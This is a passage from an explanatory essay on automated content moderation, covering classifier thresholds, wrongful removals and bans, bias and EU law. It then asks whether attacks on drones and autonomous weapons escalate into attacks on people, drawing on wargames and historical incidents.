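Moderation software often begins by checking whether a new file matches one that people have already identified as illegal or forbidden. It calculates a short code, called a hash, from the new file and compares it with the hashes of the known files. Better image hashes change little when somebody crops or compresses the picture. After a gunman filmed himself murdering worshippers in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook said it had removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them during upload.

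A new photograph or sentence matches nothing on the list, so a second program, a classifier, scores how likely it is to break a rule. Developers train the classifier on examples that people have labelled. Typically, the software removes posts that score above a threshold the company sets, sends doubtful ones to a human reviewer and leaves the rest alone.

The company may show a post to fewer people instead of deleting it, and the author often doesn't notice. Many companies also record a strike against the author and ban people who get several.

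### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts. Suppose people publish a million posts, 10,000 of which break the rules, and the company is considering three settings:

| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 4,000 | 495 | 8% |
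| Medium | 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20% |
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 52% |

Moving from the high setting to the medium one removes 2,000 more violations but adds 1,485 mistakes. Moving from medium to low removes only 1,000 more violations and adds 7,920 mistakes. The system removes the obvious violations first, and the rest are hard to separate from the harmless posts that resemble them, which are far more numerous, like the civilian trucks in a busy district.

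The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *P* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *H* the harm from leaving up a post that does, and *W* the harm from removing one that doesn't. Removal does less expected harm when *P* × *H* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *W*, which is the same as:

*P* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

If missing a violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, the company should remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%. Banning an innocent person does far more harm than deleting one of their posts, so a ban should require a higher probability of a violation unless it also prevents much more harm.

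Companies publish some figures on wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. In mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also notes that its mistakes affect fewer than one in a thousand posts, but the platforms carry so many posts that the totals are still large. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the totals from the third-quarter 2025 report as more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

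None of these figures includes the violations that Meta missed, and a company can always reduce wrongful removals by removing less. Meta loosened its enforcement in January 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had since fallen by more than 75%. Social Media Today called this misleading because Meta was also finding a smaller amount of harmful material before users reported it. In the invented example above, going back from the medium threshold to the high one would cut mistakes by 75% but double missed violations. Meta says in its defence that violating material remained about as common as before in most categories. Bullying was more common on Facebook in the third quarter, though Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in how reviewers labelled its samples.

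### YouTube in 2020

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove more and accept that some removed videos would be harmless. YouTube chose the second option, and tolerated the most mistakes in enforcing its policies on violent extremism and child safety.

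The figures for that quarter and the one before come from YouTube, from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
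| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube restored 161,000 videos in the second quarter, about 1.4% of those it had removed. The number of mistakes was probably much higher, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. About half of those appeals succeeded, but the error rate among the other removals was probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The real error rate could lie almost anywhere between 1.4% and 50%.

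Software removed YouTube videos quickly. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Some of them might never have found an audience anyway, but nobody can know in advance whether a video of a murder will find one.

YouTube also decided not to issue a strike against an uploader unless a person had reviewed the video or the company was very confident that it broke the rules. Software could still delete the video by itself. This policy is a sensible use of the distinction between objects and people, and it softened the effect of the extra mistakes. By September the company was moving back towards human reviewers.

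### Evidence of war crimes

A video of an execution looks the same whether a killer posted it to boast or a witness posted it as evidence. In 2017 YouTube began using new software to find extremist videos, and YouTube removed many videos that Syrian activists had posted to document the war, along with some of their channels. The company restored some of this material after complaints. The Syrian Archive, a group that collects such videos, had copied others before YouTube removed them.

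In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied on videos of killings posted on social media. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that about 11% of the online material it had cited in its reports as evidence of abuses was no longer available. The people who posted the material, rather than the platforms, may have deleted some of it.

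The people harmed by such a removal include victims who posted nothing and so cannot appeal. The person who posted the video may be in prison or dead. A company could avoid much of this harm by hiding the video from the public and keeping a copy for investigators, which would also make the removal truly reversible.

### Bans and police reports

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send photographs for a doctor to look at before a video appointment. Hill (2022) reported in the New York Times story *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* that Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The father, whom the newspaper called Mark, lost his email, contacts, photographs and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*.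 An investigator also obtained warrants for his internet searches, location history, messages and stored files, according to a passage from the Times story in Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022).

Mark had just taken the photographs, so they could not have been on any list of known files, and a classifier had to classify them. It may well have been right about what they showed. They were innocent because he had taken them to document a medical problem, but the images did not show that purpose.

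Human review didn't help Mark either. According to the digital rights group EFF, Google employees looked through his whole collection of family photographs, and the company refused to restore his account even after he showed it a document in which police said he had committed no crime. Police in San Francisco and Houston quickly cleared Mark and another father in a similar position.

A system can also identify a file correctly and still lead a company to punish the wrong person. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child abuse images. His report to a child safety organisation got the dataset taken down, but he lost access to his accounts for months. Deleting the file was right, but banning Russo required a judgement about what he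 knew, which a system cannot determine by identifying images, however accurately it does so.

Similar complaints about Meta multiplied in 2025. That summer, the BBC reported that Meta had banned some Instagram users for supposed child sexual exploitation, then restored their accounts after journalists asked about them. More than 100 other people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them. Meta admitted to an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem, and there is no reliable count of the mistaken bans.

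The best outside evidence on wrongful suspensions is limited. It comes from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, over 5,000 of them within the body's scope. Platforms supplied the material behind the suspension in so few cases that the body could decide fewer than 150 on the merits, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. The same rate across all 5,000 would mean about 1,750 wrongful suspensions, but the few cases with evidence may not be typical. In most of the others, the body ruled for the user by default, and platforms don't have to follow its rulings.

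### Unequal errors

Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 the computer scientist Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled offensive or harmless. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the human labels. People were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

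A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that the company had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew at the time. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, likewise warns that weak understanding of a language or context leads platforms to remove both too much and too little.

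A small difference in error rates can become a large one when removed posts count as strikes toward a ban. Suppose two people each write 500 harmless posts a year, and the software wrongly removes 0.2% of one person's posts and 0.4% of the other's. On average, the first person loses one post a year and the second loses two. If five strikes in a year lead to a ban, and the mistakes are independent and never corrected, the first person has about a 0.4% chance of a wrongful ban and the second about 5.3%. Doubling the error rate therefore makes a wrongful ban about 14 times as likely. A company that measured only the accuracy of its removals would miss most of this difference.

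### Harm from leaving posts up

Leaving a dangerous post online can be worse than removing a harmless one. Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out some 700,000 Rohingya the year before. Meta says its apps sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025. More than 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes children in imminent danger, for whom a report that waits a week for approval may come too late.

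Platforms seem to make this kind of error often. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the material, it disagreed with 52% of platforms' decisions to remove a post and 63% of their decisions to leave one up despite a complaint. People bring it the cases they expect to win, so neither figure is an error rate for all posts. But the figures count against the idea that machines simply remove too much.

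Automation also spares people from looking at the material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who had developed post-traumatic stress and other conditions after watching violence and abuse at work. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company. Once one person has identified a video of a murder, matching software can remove a million copies without anyone else having to watch them.

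A classifier doesn't end people's exposure to extreme material, because someone has to label the examples it learns from. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) mentions a Time magazine investigation into Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme material used to train an earlier version of ChatGPT. Still, labelling a sample once probably harms fewer people than continually reviewing every such post.

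### Replacing reviewers with AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside reviewers and more on advanced AI. In early tests, its systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. They could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier systems had covered about 80 languages. They also recognised a hijacked account from a combination of changes that each looked harmless, such as a new location and a new password.

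A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind and increase the other, so it doesn't explain these results. The company must still choose a threshold, but a better model gives it better options.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on reporting by the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that the company wants them to replace more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. Employees say the models still hide or remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

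Developers trained these models on past decisions by human reviewers, so they may also have learned the reviewers' prejudices, as Sap's classifiers did. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and two other co-chairs of the Oversight Board welcome the possible benefits but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to publish its test results. A faulty model can also repeat its mistake everywhere at once. Late in 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

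The reviewers have little say in this. Meta employs thousands of them through contractors and has not announced how many will lose their jobs, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Meta ended one contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan workers unemployed, RMIT reports. Some may be better off without the work, but they have lost their wages.

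Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make some of the decisions, including those on final appeals against disabled accounts and on legally required reports to the police. These are the actions that most clearly target a person. But a human decides an appeal only after the account has been disabled, and a seller who has lost her customers for two months may not get them back.

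### Reasons and appeals in European law

European law largely treats moderation as something done to a person. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022), a company that removes or demotes somebody's post, stops their payments or suspends their account must give them a clear statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. Article 20 lets users complain to the company free of charge for at least six months, and the company may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Users can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, or to court.

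The act makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam, whose senders do not have to be given reasons. This exception roughly covers the posts that are best described as objects.

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to approve a removal beforehand. It entitles the user who posted the content to an explanation and, if they complain, to human involvement, much as Asaro thinks defendants are owed a person's consideration of their case. This is a reasonable compromise for a holiday photograph, but it is worth less for a call to join tomorrow's demonstration, because decisions by Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days.

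Companies must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. A copy of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* from September 2026 shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days and classes 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of these decisions have little to do with speech. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, an independent analysis, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Removing a product listing may cost the seller money, but it hardly restricts anyone's speech.

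Appeals have corrected many mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. But in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively, as EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes.

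The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes further for serious decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, the purpose is to keep a person from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision, an idea closely tied to dignity.

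Deleting one joke probably has no significant effect in this sense, but closing the account someone earns a living from probably does. Cases in between depend on the person. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account the platform X had automatically made harder to find. The court accepted that the restriction significantly affected him because he used the account professionally. The same restriction on a rarely used account might not have counted as significant, and the software would have no obvious way to distinguish the two accounts.

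Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

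The Digital Services Act gives the least protection where a company's action is most clearly directed at a person. Article 18 requires companies to tell the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, and it doesn't require an employee to check first. Article 17 doesn't require a company to explain its decision to report someone to the police, and Article 20 doesn't require it to hear complaints about that decision. There are good reasons for this. A warning could help a real abuser destroy evidence, and police normally investigate before they arrest anyone. The police cleared Mark, but an investigator had already obtained warrants for his messages and location history.

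## Whether attacks on machines lead to attacks on people

Google's software flagged a father's photographs, and the police then investigated him. The consequences for people can be much worse when a country loses a machine. Nobody dies when one state shoots down another's drone, but the government that lost it may decide to respond in a way that kills people.

Some argue that fighting between machines saves lives, because a government that has lost only equipment is under less pressure to kill anyone in return. Others argue that leaders will use force more often if they risk only machines, and that weapons might start a war nobody chose by reacting faster than people can. Both effects could be real, in which case the outcome depends on which is larger.

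### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew of two, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether having people on board explains differences like this.

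Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

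| Recommendation or concern | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Strike Katunian forces or bases | 0 | 3 |
| Send forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1, but only "if easy" | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

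Seven games are very few, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. This makes sense because an enemy who fires at a crewed aircraft has shown a willingness to kill.

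The games are weaker evidence about what happens after a response, because nobody played Katunia and each game ended once the team had recommended what to do. The players were also military personnel, whereas elected leaders usually make the final decision and may care more about public opinion.

A crew's deaths don't always lead to strikes either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed 31 people. Lin-Greenberg cites the large American mobilisation that followed, but President Nixon did not attack North Korea.

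The experiment also provides little evidence about autonomy. A person flies a Predator by remote control, so the teams' scenarios differed in whether anyone was on board, but people made the decisions in all of them. The results support the idea that governments care less about losing objects than about losing people, but they don't show that governments would react calmly to an attack that a machine had chosen.

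### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

In June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone was a version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk and cost about $130 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Trump Called Off a US Military Strike on Iran*. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had been in Iranian airspace.

President Trump (2019) wrote in *Tweets of June 21, 2019* that American forces had been ready to strike three sites when a general told him that 150 people would die. He said he stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because it was not "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". It is unclear how close the attack came to happening. According to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019), he told NBC that he had not given final approval and that no planes were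 in the air. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

This is unusually direct evidence for the first view, because the president himself gave the lack of a crew as a reason for restraint, though he may have had other reasons. The case is only partly reassuring, because the government had prepared to kill about 150 people over an empty aircraft. By Trump's account, he called off the attack because he asked how many people would die and had time to think about the answer. He also said he found it "hard to believe it was intentional", according to The Iran Primer, a collection of his statements. A weapon programmed to retaliate at once would have left no time to consider either the deaths or the intent.

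According to WOAI's *Trump Confirms He Called Off Iran Airstrikes 10 Minutes Before Launches* (2019), Iran said it had spared a nearby US Navy P-8 aircraft with 35 people on board. If this is true, the Iranians also treated an attack on an uncrewed aircraft as a less serious step. That may be a problem, because they might not have fired at all if only the crewed plane had been there.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

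Lin-Greenberg acknowledges this problem. In another wargame, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution*, a Boston University report on a talk about Lin-Greenberg's book of the same name, describes the likely result as more frequent but generally less intense conflict.

Whether drones save lives overall therefore depends on how much more frequent the incidents become. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to deadly retaliation half the time, and the loss of a drone does so one time in twenty. Using drones then reduces the number of deadly retaliations unless countries lose more than ten times as many drones as they would have lost crewed aircraft. (This leaves out the crews, whose lives drones save anyway.)

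The calculation assumes that a government is equally likely to retaliate for its fifth lost drone as for its first. If the chance of retaliation stays at 5%, a country that loses five drones has about a 23% chance of retaliating at least once. If the chance rises by five percentage points with each loss, the figure is about 56%. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to weaken restraint, especially in countries with few drones, but the main experiment tested only one loss.

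One of the drone teams in the game planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would put pilots at risk on a mission that had previously endangered none.

In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot several of them down. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, but neither side went on to attack the other's forces. The outcome was restrained, although Russia would have been much less likely to send twenty crewed bombers.

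In May, India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones across their border during four days of fighting. The fighting began with Indian missile strikes on Pakistan, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Having drones to fight with did not stop the two governments from attacking each other's air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire.

### Fast trading and fast war

People made the important decisions in all these cases. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is worried about what would happen if they didn't. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compares interacting weapons with the trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010. The argument runs roughly as follows:

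1. Competitors keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its system will behave with the other's.
2. Each system reacts to what the other does, so a mistake by one can set off a series of responses.
3. The responses come too fast for people to understand, and much of the damage occurs before anyone can intervene.
4. An opponent who works out how a system behaves can provoke it deliberately.
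5. An exchange can stop trading for everyone, but in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

Suppose two warships each carry 40 missiles, and each has a system that answers any attack 30 seconds later with twice as many missiles. A false radar track leads the first ship to fire one missile. The second fires two, the first fires four, and so on. Two and a half minutes after the first missile, the second ship is due to fire 32 but has only 30 left, so it fires those. The ships have then fired 61 missiles because of a radar error, even though both systems followed their rules.

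The example also shows how war differs from trading. A trading program can keep sending orders as long as its credit lasts, but ships run out of missiles, and missiles take time to arrive. The fight would spread from two ships to two countries only if somebody sent more forces or had already given other machines permission to join in. War is worse than trading in another respect, because a damaged ship gives its navy a reason to attack again, whereas a share that has fallen too far attracts buyers, who push the price back up.

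What the systems may shoot at also matters. Two defensive guns that fire only at incoming missiles can't start a fight with each other, because neither fires until the other side launches a missile. The danger comes from letting a machine fire back at whoever attacked it, as Canning recommended in his slides, writing that robots should "kill the source".

Scharre acknowledges that researchers dispute the cause of the Flash Crash, so it is uncertain how much of it resulted from programs reacting to one another. There is even less military evidence. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. An automated system had provoked an attack from its own side, but a human fired the missile, nobody died, and the exchange ended after one shot.

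A person can also stop an escalation by doubting the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Scharre points out that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. But people can also see an attack where there is none, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter.

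In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that war too fast for humans to control might be several decades away, and that people still controlled most drones in Ukraine remotely. Such a war could come sooner, because jamming already gives armies a reason to let drones choose their own targets.

Countries may be able to make such a war less likely even if no one enforces rules between them. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game about uncrewed craft near China, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these craft even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. One side's restraint could help because an exchange escalates only if both sides keep responding. In the example of the two warships, if either system had needed human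 approval after its first volley, the ships would have fired at most seven missiles before a person had to decide. However, the ship that waited might be hit, and its navy would have to accept that risk.

### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the research organisation RAND describes a wargame in which China faced the United States, Japan and other American allies. All of them had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, recounts the main moves:

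| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| China's AI directs one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The Americans can't see the point, and the blockade fails |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations against shipping | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the United States send forces to hunt submarines | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine | The first people die |
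| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | The fleets suffer damage and casualties, and withdraw |

The Chinese players may have thought that attacking an uncrewed ship and aircraft carried little risk. But after losing both, the Japanese and American players decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a crewed submarine. A wargame in which only one drone is lost can't show this kind of breakdown in restraint.

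RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. However, the first deaths seem to have resulted from a decision that people made after two losses. The game therefore supports the worry about low-stakes attacks on objects at least as much as the worry about speed.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are machines. Escalation is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger, as with China's AI and its crewed submarine. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. If so, removing people from danger could make the first attack more likely even if it made retaliation milder.

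This was an exploratory game, and different players might have acted differently. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran a more systematic study, a randomised trial using crisis simulations, which varied what players knew about how much a rival power used AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that what players knew had no observable effect on their strategy. But the study was about AI in a rival's forces generally, so it doesn't show that two autonomous weapons would be safe near each other.

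Newer war games haven't settled whether attacks on machines lead to attacks on people. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part in a simulated conflict and warns that the decisions the team made could soon arise in a real one, because the United States is developing fleets of cheap AI-enabled drones to counter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such a game can show what people might decide in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. In September 2026, an article in War on the Rocks argued that researchers studying AI and escalation should design games as experiments and run them many times instead of relying on anecdotes.

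### Banning weapons that threaten peace

Governments have to write rules before such evidence exists. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a way to do this for weapons that don't target people. They first ask whether using the weapon would violate anyone's rights or a soldier's duties to others. If it would, no benefit can justify using it. These deontological objections don't apply to an attack on an uninhabited satellite or a fight between two drones, so in such cases they ask whether allowing the weapon would endanger peace.

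Amoroso and Tamburrini's best example is an underwater drone that follows submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The drone has to be autonomous because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, and following a submarine injures nobody. But a country relies on its hidden submarines to strike back after a nuclear attack. If it thought an enemy could find them all, it might be tempted to fire first in a crisis. Amoroso and Tamburrini would therefore support a ban on using drones this way, whatever the level of human control.

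This is a serious objection to the categorical version of the argument about objects, since a machine that only follows another machine could make nuclear war more likely. It is less clearly an objection to autonomy, because a crewed vessel that could follow the same submarines would be just as dangerous, and having a person approve each change of course would not reduce the danger. Autonomy matters mainly because it could make the drones cheap enough to follow every submarine at once.

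Amoroso and Tamburrini also argue that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war, because voters and legislators are less likely to object when none of their own soldiers will die. They cite the American and British decisions not to attack Syria in 2013, which they attribute to public and parliamentary opposition. This example is weak support, because the planned strikes would have relied largely on long-range missiles, which put few troops at risk, and many people opposed them anyway. Their argument is still plausible, but it applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons.

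Even their expectation that Iron Dome will have no destabilising effects is debatable. By stopping rockets before they kill anyone, it gives an Israeli government less reason to retaliate, but it also makes retaliation safer, because fewer of the rockets an enemy fires in response will get through.
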